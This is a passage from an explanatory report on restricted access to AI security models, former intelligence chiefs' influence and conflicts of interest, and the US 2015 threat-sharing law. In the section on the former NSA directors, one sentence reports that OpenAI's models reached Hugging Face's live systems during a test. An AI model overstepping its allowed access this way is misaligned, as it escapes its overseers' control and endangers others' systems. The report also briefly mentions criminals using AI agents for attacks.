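OpenAI began earlier and let individuals in from the start. It announced a pilot on February 5 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). People who passed an automated identity check would get fewer refusals when asking for help with security work, and a limited set of organizations would get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added more tiers, the highest with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it had trained for security tasks. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the first participants included open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers, and large enterprises.

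OpenAI presented its own approach as an alternative to Anthropic's. A week after the Glasswing launch, Fouad Matin, who works on cybersecurity at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in the field (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). OpenAI's more permissive model would at first go only to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers, according to the same article.

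OpenAI's approach soon became more like Anthropic's. On April 30, OpenAI said it would offer its next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders" who applied with their credentials and a description of their plans. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticized Anthropic for placing similar restrictions on Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the rollout, which began a week after the announcement.

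In June, OpenAI started the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 two months later. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September, it limited the model's most advanced security features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

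Admitting individuals means checking large numbers of them, and in August 2026 OpenAI's checks went wrong. Users who had passed verification reported around August 19 that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue, a model for verified defenders. They posted in a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. A reply on the company's behalf attributed the problem to "a technical issue" affecting "a limited set of users" and told them to verify again. Several did so and were rejected.

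One of them had used the model for more than a month. In a second thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), this user writes that OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault but said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. These accounts from the people affected are unverified and don't show how many lost access or for how long, but they suggest a malfunction rather than a decision to expel researchers. OpenAI's rules also allow it to temporarily revoke access when it detects suspicious activity above certain thresholds, but OpenAI did not mention this in its forum reply.

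The reason for being turned away makes little difference to a researcher halfway through an investigation. An automated check can admit many more people than Anthropic could invite individually, but it needs a working appeals process for people it wrongly rejects.

### The case for restricted release and the objections

Giving a model like Mythos Preview to defenders first is the only option that gives them time to repair flaws before attackers have an equal tool. A release to everyone would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders, and in modeling, exposure nearly doubled when both sides had equally strong tools. If the company gave the model to nobody, the flaws would remain until someone else's model found them. Anthropic adds that in May no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, so a public release with restrictions was not yet a safe alternative.

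Choosing large partners also makes practical sense because patches from Microsoft or Google reach customers in every country, including customers who have never heard of Glasswing.

Even so, the launch partners were all American, and Anthropic, a private company, chose them. They included security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait or use weaker models. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, although no government designed it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since partners who come to depend on the model become paying customers. Its April announcement suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to run such work.

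Organizations outside the United States also depend on the American government for access to frontier models. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that companies and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning, and conclude that access is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days. A European hospital network that builds its defenses on such a model therefore needs a plan for losing it.

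Leaving out independent researchers is harder to defend, because they find so many flaws. Before the launch, individuals without a stated employer had found 34 percent of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' own products, while the firms' internal teams had found 13 percent. Anthropic could vet Apple more easily than thousands of strangers, some of whom might sell what they find. But OpenAI was already verifying individuals two months before Glasswing began, so the difficulty of vetting them did not require excluding them all.

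Some smaller organizations, like the invented hospital, need patches and the staff to install them more than they need Mythos Preview. Others, like the hospital's vendor, need a good tool for searching code. By May, a small vendor could buy Claude Security, a scanning product that then used the public model Opus 4.7. Customers had fixed more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. It was a substantial but weaker substitute for Mythos Preview, and a volunteer project may not be able to afford it.

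The head start was also short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement. By May, that model had completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests, although the public version came with safeguards. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the attack once in July, and its maker had scheduled the release of the weights for July 27, less than four months after Glasswing's launch.

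Before the launch, Glasswing vendors typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative. At that pace, a flaw that Mythos Preview found on April 7 would have been patched on July 25, two days before Kimi K3 was due. Customers would still have had to install the patch, which takes many organizations another month or more. Vendors can move faster when they want to. Among the serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found, those that had been patched took two weeks on average to fix.

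Kimi K3 is also well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, so attackers who relied on it in July did not yet have an equal tool. The head start was probably long enough to protect machines whose owners install updates from flaws that vendors found in the first weeks and fixed promptly. It helped much less with flaws found in late summer, or with the thousands that no one had checked yet.

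## Intelligence chiefs and the case for cooperation

Several former heads of American security agencies want companies and governments to defend networks together. One of them, Jen Easterly, led CISA from 2021 to 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, she wrote that her former agency "could play a critical coordinating role" in the response, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. By April 28, the NSA and CAISI had access to the model but CISA did not (Sabin, *Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Few people have experience comparable to that of these former officials, but several of them also hold positions with companies that sell or invest in AI and security products.

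### What companies and governments each know

The basic argument for cooperation is that companies see attacks in their own logs, while governments can intercept attackers' communications. Governments can also take actions that would be illegal for a company, such as arresting attackers or breaking into their servers. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional staff member, told Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity differs from other areas of national security because the people "taking defensive actions on behalf of the whole country are private citizens".

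In the invented case, the hospital's staff know that someone at the address 203.0.113.45 came in through the administrator page, but not who it was. Suppose an intelligence agency has intercepted messages showing that a criminal group rented that server and plans to attack 40 other hospitals. The agency doesn't know which flaw the group is using. Together, the agency and the hospital could tell all 40 what to patch and which address to block.

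Keith Alexander, who led the NSA from 2005 to 2014, uses a 2008 case to show what government specialists can do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026), he said that a team of five found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified Defense Department system, and that the breach was over within 42 hours. The team could search and repair that system without asking anyone because it belonged to the government. To do the same on a private hospital's network, the team would need the hospital's permission and help.

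AI makes the case for cooperation more urgent. The hospital took 25 days to notice the theft of its scans. The criminals who used AI agents took about 34 hours to copy login tokens from more than 40 organizations, so a warning that took 25 days would have come too late for every victim. In Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, and two other security leaders say that AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them.

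But the shortage of time is a reason to act fast, and cooperation can be slow. If an agency needs two days to declassify a warning, a 34-hour attack is over before the warning arrives, and automatic updates would have helped the victims more. Cooperation also would not have shortened the 43 days the hospital took to install the patch. In September 2026, officials and executives said simple attacks were still far more consequential than anything AI was doing (Geller, 2026, *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*).

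### Four former NSA directors on one stage

Alexander described the 2008 breach on March 24, 2026, at the RSAC Conference in San Francisco, one of the largest gatherings of the cybersecurity industry. His three successors as NSA director, Mike Rogers, Paul Nakasone and Tim Haugh, joined him. All four had also led Cyber Command. Ted Schlein, chairman of the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures, moderated the discussion.

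| Former director | Main worry | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander (2005–2014) | The country has not thought through what China could do to it, especially with AI | A law requiring companies to tell CISA about intrusions they detect |
| Rogers (2014–2018) | The United States does not deter cyberattacks, and politicians avoid the effort of changing that | Thresholds, set by Congress, for an official response |
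| Nakasone (2018–2024) | People have grown numb to attacks, and agencies have lost staff and contact with industry | Freedom for the president to decide when to respond |
| Haugh (2024–2025) | China has hackers in place inside critical infrastructure, and nobody has settled who answers for AI agents | Debate on more offensive responses to China, and clear rules on responsibility for AI |

Rogers and Nakasone disagreed about whether the law should define when a cyberattack warrants an American response. Rogers wanted Congress to set thresholds based on the cost of the damage, the time needed for repairs and the number of deaths. Nakasone said the threshold for a military response is "whatever the President says it is." He objected that setting thresholds in law would show adversaries exactly how much they could do without provoking a response.

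Both positions have drawbacks. If a law promised a response to any attack that caused $1 billion in damage, a hostile state could aim for $900 million. If only the president knows the threshold, a hostile state may cross it by mistake or conclude that it doesn't exist. Cheap AI attacks make thresholds harder to design, because four hundred intrusions that each cause $5 million in damage add up to $2 billion without any of them coming near the limit. Congress could write a law that counts related attacks together, but someone would have to prove the connection with evidence from the logs of hundreds of companies.

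Alexander's proposal addresses that problem. He thought a reporting requirement might have contained the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders got into thousands of government and company networks by tampering with a software supplier. The requirement would have helped only if a company had noticed the intrusion early.

Rogers complained that the United States lacks "a single major piece of cyber legislation" (CyberScoop, *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping*, 2026). He overstated the gap, since the 2015 Sharing Act already protects companies that share threat data, but that law does not do what he or Alexander wanted.

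"I would definitely say we have not achieved deterrence," Rogers said in Defense One's *Ex-NSA leaders say Americans are becoming 'numb' to cyber threats* (2026). But a month later, Mandia told reporters that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from shutting off the power. Both can be right if the threat of retaliation deters sabotage but not theft, spying or Chinese hackers who enter a power company's network and wait.

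All four men once commanded offensive operations, and none argued against them. Alexander said that a country living in "a big glass house" needs an offensive capability. Nakasone had told reporters a year earlier that the United States should conduct more offensive operations but needed other things too, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*. At Cyber Command he had promoted "persistent engagement", which means staying in constant contact with enemy hackers and disrupting them before they attack. Lori Reynolds, who once led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, said in April 2026 that this approach was "insufficient by itself". Its designers had a small number of sophisticated adversaries in mind, and AI will probably increase that number.

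Haugh raised a more specific worry about AI agents than the others did in their remarks on AI. He said organizations need to know who is responsible when an AI system acts without a person involved. Four months later, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's live systems during a test, the kind of case he had in mind.

The former directors were closest to agreement on working with industry. Nakasone said the government had "lost ground" in its outreach to companies through CISA, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Haugh said joint work with companies gives the United States an incredible intelligence advantage, but warned that China has copied the approach. Rogers thought the companies that own the networks were energized, and he blamed the government.

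### Careers after government

Former chiefs influence policy through many kinds of position, and Nakasone has held most of them. He left the NSA and Cyber Command in February 2024 and became the founding director of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University, where he is also a research professor and adviser to the chancellor (Vanderbilt University, *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors*, 2024). He joined OpenAI's board that June. In December he joined the board of WitnessAI, another AI company (AllSides, *Former NSA chief joins board of second AI company in one year*, 2024). He also became an adviser to Schlein's firm, Ballistic Ventures, where his job includes assessing its investments (SecurityWeek, *Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone Joins Ballistic Ventures as Strategic Advisor*).

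Nakasone's position at OpenAI carried the most formal power. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) set up to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. The committee now oversees safety and security practices across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A member can therefore argue against releasing a dangerous model before the public has heard of it. The announcements show that Nakasone had this opportunity, but they do not identify a decision he changed.

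Chris Inglis had more direct influence because he returned to government. He was the NSA's deputy director from 2006 to 2014, then spent seven years as a managing director of Paladin Capital Group, which invests in security companies. President Biden then made him the country's first National Cyber Director. In August 2026 Paladin announced that he was a managing director again.

Other former officials have advisory or public roles. Joe Hartman, a former acting director of the NSA, joined the advisory board of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity institute, in May 2026 (Dillon, 2026). Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, joined the advisory board of the AI security firm Starseer (Starseer, 2025). Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, testified to a House subcommittee in April 2026 and made six recommendations to improve CISA's work with the companies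 that run data centers, telephone networks and satellites (Montgomery, 2026).

Influence is easier to document in less famous cases. Leiserson told Cybersecurity Dive that his office learned from technical experts at RSAC and other conferences that an international export-control regime was about to restrict cybersecurity software. Otherwise, he said, "we would never have known about this as an issue." The congressman he worked for, Jim Langevin, then joined other lawmakers in repeatedly pressing the White House to renegotiate the rules. Easterly's appeal for CISA to coordinate the response to Mythos Preview reached a larger audience, but three weeks after the announcement CISA still did not have the model.

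Allan Friedman, a former CISA adviser, gives a similar account of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps customers find out whether it contains a flawed one. He says repeated criticism at RSAC shaped the idea. Both men are describing their own work and like the conference, but their accounts suggest that specialists with a particular problem may influence policy more than a general's warning does.

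### A statement by serving officials and a letter by companies

In June 2026, six serving officials made their own appeal by signing NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They lead cybersecurity work in the Five Eyes countries, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely. The signatories include Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA. Two months later, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* jointly with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies.

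| | Five Eyes statement, June 22 | Open letter, August 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Company leaders and boards | All organizations, security firms, governments and AI companies |
| Main requests | Take systems offline where possible, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access, rehearse for breaches | Fix the worst weaknesses, give more defenders capable AI, help poorly funded services directly, share threat intelligence |
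| Money | None mentioned | Requests for funding from governments and AI companies, with no amounts |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Binding duties | None | None |

The Five Eyes officials wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Several news reports made this forecast more specific. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that models with advanced hacking abilities would be publicly available within the year, and Regan, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, wrote of major attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses. The officials did not explicitly predict either, and their forecast is vague enough that it would be hard to prove wrong.

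CyberScoop pointed out that the officials cited no classified evidence and that their advice has been largely the same for decades. The officials acknowledged that the actions were not new, but old advice can still be right, and Verizon's patching figures show how many organizations have yet to follow it. However, the officials put all the work on companies and promised nothing from their own agencies, such as faster warnings. Olivia Shen, a security researcher at the University of Sydney, told Regan that large corporations would be better prepared and that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks".

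The companies' letter deals with that problem more directly. Its signatories want governments to pay for defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They want hospitals, water utilities and local governments to have hands-on help as well as tools, and they propose measuring progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are better measures than the number of flaws found, which was the headline figure for Project Glasswing.

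By the time of TechInformed's report, the letter had more than 150 supporters, including Hugging Face and major banks. Supporters did not have to commit any money, and the letter does not name anyone to collect the proposed measurements. If 1,000 small hospitals each needed one more security worker at $120,000 a year, they would spend $120 million annually. That is more than the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic promised for Glasswing, and those credits cannot be used to pay people to install patches.

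The letter also serves its signatories' commercial interests. The signatories ask governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access programs, which OpenAI and Anthropic run, and to give public services AI that some of the signatories sell. A town considering such AI because of the letter should first ask whether a second technician would meet its needs better than an expensive model.

### Conflicts of interest

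Critics can make a similar complaint about former officials. In 2025, while he was on OpenAI's board, Nakasone told an audience in Munich that the side that integrates AI "as quickly as possible" would win. The Record's *Putting the human back into AI is key* identified him by his university post and did not mention the board. In their coverage of the 2026 panel, Broadband Breakfast, CyberScoop and Defense One all named Schlein's firm, but none mentioned that Nakasone had become its adviser. Haugh has also become an adviser to the firm, according to Venture Capital Journal's *Ballistic Ventures recruits retired US Air Force General Timothy Haugh*. Paladin, where Inglis works, publicly applauded the open letter four days after it appeared.

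None of this shows that the men said anything they did not believe. Nakasone was calling for more aggressive cyber operations and better relations with industry before he had a financial interest in most of these questions, and the companies announced the appointments themselves. American law restricts retired generals and senior officials from lobbying their former departments for a year or two, but it does not stop them from joining a company's board or giving speeches. People listening to a speech in 2026 may not know about an appointment announced in 2024. Speakers and journalists could fix this by mentioning the relevant positions each time.

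Defenders of these appointments usually argue that the expertise is rare. Very few people have run both a signals intelligence agency and a military cyber command, as Nakasone has, and OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Fortune, 2024). Some former officials also keep their security clearances, so an agency can show them secret evidence and they can advise a company on how seriously to take a threat. The company has to trust their judgment because it can't see the evidence.

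Experience with attackers does not make someone a reliable forecaster of AI. Joyce said in The Cipher Brief's *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024) that AI could not find zero-day vulnerabilities and that defenders had the advantage, though he qualified this by saying AI was "not there yet". Less than two years later, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws. A person who ran the NSA's defensive work may know better than anyone how Russian spies choose their targets, but still be no better than an AI researcher at predicting what next year's model can do.

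Another objection is the risk of surveillance, because OpenAI holds a vast number of private conversations. People who distrust the NSA have reason to dislike seeing its former head on the company's board, but a board seat is not evidence that the NSA can read those conversations. The board also has to protect them from foreign spies, and it benefits from having someone who knows how spies work. Public rules on when the company gives data to any government would be a better safeguard than keeping former intelligence chiefs off the board.

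Former intelligence chiefs may also favor offense and secrecy out of habit. Their agencies benefit when some flaws remain unknown, an interest hospitals do not share. The panelists argued most sharply over when to retaliate, but retaliation does not fix the flaws in vulnerable machines. The Five Eyes officials asked readers to accept a forecast without seeing the evidence. Regan reports that in the same month, dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives urged the Trump administration to adopt "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

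The charge fits some of them better than others. Alexander wanted companies to report to CISA, which has no offensive role. Nakasone said in 2025 that the United States could be more open about some of its past operations. The companies share the generals' wish to hit back, and their open letter asks governments to "impose costs on attackers". Companies cannot lawfully do that themselves, so governments contribute some offensive capability to the arrangement.

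### Retaliation against former officials

A president can also revoke a security clearance. On April 9, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led CISA in Trump's first term. The White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* accuses him of censorship and of falsely denying that the 2020 election was rigged, although his denial was correct. The memorandum also orders agencies to review his conduct in office and six years of CISA's activities.

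In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs was an executive, until they had completed a review. Krebs resigned a week later, telling colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's", according to The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying 'this is my fight'*. Axios' *Cyber community slowly rallies around Krebs* (2025) reported that lawmakers and former officials were only starting to rally around him six days after the memorandum. The Justice Department later confirmed that it was investigating him, according to Mediaite's *DOJ's Shocking Investigation Into Chris Krebs For Stating Trump Lost 2020 Election*. Any security firm with government customers now has a reason to hesitate before hiring a former official who has displeased the president.

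Trump had also fired the NSA's two top officials, including Haugh, that month. Reuters' *Ex-CISA boss says Trump actions risk 'dangerously degrading' US cyber defenses* (2025) reports a former CISA head's warning that such moves put the nation's digital defenses at risk. Other former officials have been more guarded. When an audience asked Nakasone in February 2025 about Trump's removal of senior military officers, he said that the president gets to choose his own adviser. That may be his own view, or the one he thinks a retired general should express. But if former officials keep quiet to protect a clearance or an employer, the public loses some of the independent judgment that makes them worth listening to.

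Easterly criticized Trump's demands for loyalty at the RSAC Conference in 2025. Three months later, after a far-right activist objected, the military academy at West Point withdrew a teaching post it had offered her. Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, ordered the withdrawal, according to Briefly's *CISA won't attend infosec industry's biggest conference*. Driscoll resigned in 2026 after months of tension with the defense secretary, and OpenAI hired him in November to advise on national security, as Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports.

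In January 2026 the organizer of the RSAC Conference made Easterly its chief executive. Nextgov's *Trump officials consider skipping premier cyber conference* (2026) reported the same day that administration officials were discussing whether to skip the conference. Eight days later, speakers from CISA, the FBI and the NSA were no longer on the schedule, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said it was being careful with taxpayers' money. The administration has never confirmed that Easterly was the reason, but the timing makes it likely.

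More than 43,000 people attended the conference. The missing speakers included the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, one of the offices whose contact with industry Nakasone said had weakened. The White House had published a national cyber strategy a few weeks earlier and promised to work closely with industry, but no federal official was there to explain it. Denise Anderson, who chairs the National Council of ISACs, said nobody really understood what the strategy meant or what part companies were supposed to play.

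## Threat-intelligence sharing under the 2015 US law

The ISACs that Anderson represents work only if companies tell each other about attacks. The hypothetical hospital's June 3 record could protect dozens of other hospitals, but a cautious lawyer might well advise against sharing it.

### Why firms hesitate to share

A patient whose scans the criminals copied could use the record in court as evidence that the hospital took 43 days to install a patch. Someone could also sue if the record mistakenly included personal information. A regulator might read the record and open an investigation. Antitrust law also makes lawyers wary of private exchanges between competing hospitals. If news of the attack leaked, patients might go elsewhere.

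The hospital also gains little from writing the record. Suppose its staff spend $2,000 worth of time on it, and each of 40 other hospitals saves $500 on average by reading it. Together the others save $20,000, but the hospital that wrote the record pays the full $2,000. Each hospital does best by reading the others' records without writing its own, but if they all do that, no records get written.

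### What the Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove most of the legal worries about sharing threat intelligence. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. *Cybersecurity* (United States Code, 2024) contains the main protections.

| Worry | What the Act does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss them | Patients can still sue over the theft itself |
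| Antitrust law | Lets competitors exchange threat data and help each other against attacks | Price-fixing, boycotts and swapping customer lists stay illegal |
| Regulators | Bars them from using the record to punish lawful activities | They may use it when writing new security rules, and other laws may still require a report |
| Publicity | Exempts the record from freedom-of-information requests | The news can still leak |
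| Trade secrets and legal privilege | Sharing with the government waives neither | |

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which include traces of an attack and descriptions of a flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a rule for blocking an address. The United States Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires a hospital that shares a record of an attack to guard the record against theft. Before sending it, the hospital must also remove any information it knows to be personal that does not directly relate to the threat.

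The hospital may send the record to any company or ISAC. Under the United States Code's *Protection from liability*, sharing the record with the government is generally protected from lawsuits only if the hospital uses the channel at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. It may email the NSA instead, but it would normally lose that protection. The hospital doesn't have to use the DHS channel to be protected in follow-up conversations about a record it has already shared or in talks with its own regulator. The president can open a second channel at another agency, but not at the NSA or anywhere else in the Defense Department.

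*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, stresses that the Act applies "notwithstanding" any other law. A hospital's lawyer therefore does not have to check every federal and state privacy law before approving the record.

The Act does not solve the problem of hospitals that receive threat indicators but never contribute any. It creates no duty to share, and it forbids the government to withhold indicators from a company for not contributing. This keeps sharing voluntary, but it also prevents the government from using the most obvious incentive. Private groups can still use that incentive, and the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership group for security companies, requires its members to contribute.

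### How a record travels

The hospital could send its record through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), an exchange that CISA has run since 2016. AIS uses a common format, so one organization's software can read another's records. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, describes what happens after a record is sent.

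Software checks the record for personal information and passes anything suspicious to a person. CISA hides the hospital's identity and attaches a score that helps recipients decide whether to trust the record. The record can then go into three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for organizations that have signed a closer agreement with CISA. A clinic in another state that receives the public collection could block 203.0.113.45 at its firewall soon afterwards.

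However, the hospital marked its record "for healthcare organizations only", and AIS has no collection for a single sector. The hospital would have to drop that limit or send the record to the healthcare ISAC. CISA officials told DHS OIG that the lack of single-sector collections also keeps some federal bodies from contributing, because their rules let them share only within their own sector.

### Two lapses and three extensions

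Congress gave the Act a ten-year life. Since that ran out, the Act has depended on bills that fund the government.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force for its original term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
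| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The second extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. It applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Rein. A company that shared records during the shutdown was therefore protected in the end, but could not have counted on that at the time.

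As of November 23, 2026, the Act was still due to expire on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with those companies angered Paul. Paul's amendment does address a different subject from the Act, which covers technical threat data and not what people post.

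Supporters are trying to bypass him through the defense bill. The House-passed version would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The groups asking Congress to keep that provision include banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But the Senate had not begun debating its own version after a vote to start debate failed in July.

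Democrats won both chambers in November, so Paul will lose his chairmanship in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defense bill's future uncertain. A fourth short extension in December followed by a longer one in 2027 seems at least as likely as a ten-year renewal this year.

The lapses also give some evidence of how much the Act matters. The first lasted six weeks and seemed to have a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" since the long-term authority ended, but he thinks the uncertainty may have kept new organizations from starting to share.

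That pattern makes sense if companies that already share can rely on existing contracts and habits, while newcomers can rely only on the Act. Companies may also have guessed that Congress would renew it retroactively. The evidence therefore does not show what would happen if the Act ended permanently, but it casts doubt on the strongest warnings. In July 2026, industry associations wrote that another lapse would put Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, "fundamentally at risk", according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

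### The bodies that do the sharing

The first information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), for banks, opened in 1999, a year after President Bill Clinton encouraged industries to set up such centers. Companies in each sector usually run and fund their ISAC. An ISAC can remove a member's name before passing on a record, so members worry less about their reputation. Its analysts also know the equipment used by members such as hospitals or power companies.

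While AIS shares data automatically between machines, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, set up in 2021, brings together people from technology companies, security firms and agencies to plan for attacks and respond to them. In January 2025, the collaborative published a playbook on how AI companies and their customers could report incidents to CISA.

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center opened in 2020 and works mainly with companies that supply the military. Its analysts can compare what a company sees with what the NSA has intercepted, and combining the two would have identified the group behind 203.0.113.45. A hospital would not normally qualify for the center's services.

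### Evidence on whether sharing works

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program has had the closest scrutiny, because the Act requires inspectors general to review the government's sharing every two years. The DHS Office of Inspector General reports these totals for AIS.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
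| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared threat intelligence depends almost entirely on one or two contributors. It fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Washington Times (2024). It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

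Those shares both equal about 4.4 million records, so the company probably sent the same records to both collections and the total counts them twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, an improvement of about 40 percent on the year before rather than the tenfold increase in the headline figure.

Supporters of the Act have also chosen favorable years. To illustrate the Act's success, WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) compares the 12 million records of 2020, the highest total in the inspector general's series, with 300,000 in 2017. The inspector general's starting figure is much higher, at 1.7 million.

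Participation fell by 65 percent from its peak. In a 2024 review, the inspector general blamed this partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, The Record reported. CISA began working on one that September. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That could be good value if each participant were an ISAC that passed records to hundreds of hospitals, but not if each were a single company that rarely opened them.

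Measures of usefulness are weaker still. For the 2025 review, the inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all from the private sector. Those they interviewed called AIS useful, but people who find a service useless are less likely to answer questions about it. The staff also checked 34 unclassified records and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately, but neither the interviews nor this check measured whether shared records stopped attacks.

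Earlier reviews were more critical of the information's quality. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving it, and Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reported that participants did not always get the information they needed. CISA has since added its trust score. Its officials say that recipients can handle the volume but have trouble picking out the records that matter to their sector. For example, a small hospital could receive millions of IP addresses and have no way to tell which one to worry about.

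AI makes this problem worse because when AI agents rewrite malware to avoid detection, as in the Russian espionage case, a file's fingerprint can become useless within hours. Descriptions of how a group behaves stay useful longer, but a firewall cannot act on them automatically. CISA plans to fold AIS into a platform that goes beyond traditional indicators.

For the other bodies, most of the public evidence is testimony and individual cases. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the group, and the resulting information went to 80 countries. The case is a good example of cooperation, but it does not show how much the Act contributed, since companies might have worked with the FBI without it during such a serious attack.

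### What CISA has lost

AIS lost most of its participants before the Trump administration's cuts in 2025, but the cuts weakened much of what remained. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff that year. Daniel says that CISA now issues fewer alerts and that NIST adds explanatory detail to only some of the flaws in the public catalog. He attributes both changes to lower "staffing and dollars".

Partnerships also suffered when CISA ended its agreement in September 2025 with the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that runs the ISAC for state and local governments. The ISAC now charges for membership, which is hardest on the small towns that most need help. A year later, the Center for Internet Security began a pilot with OpenAI to improve state and local defenses (StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026)).

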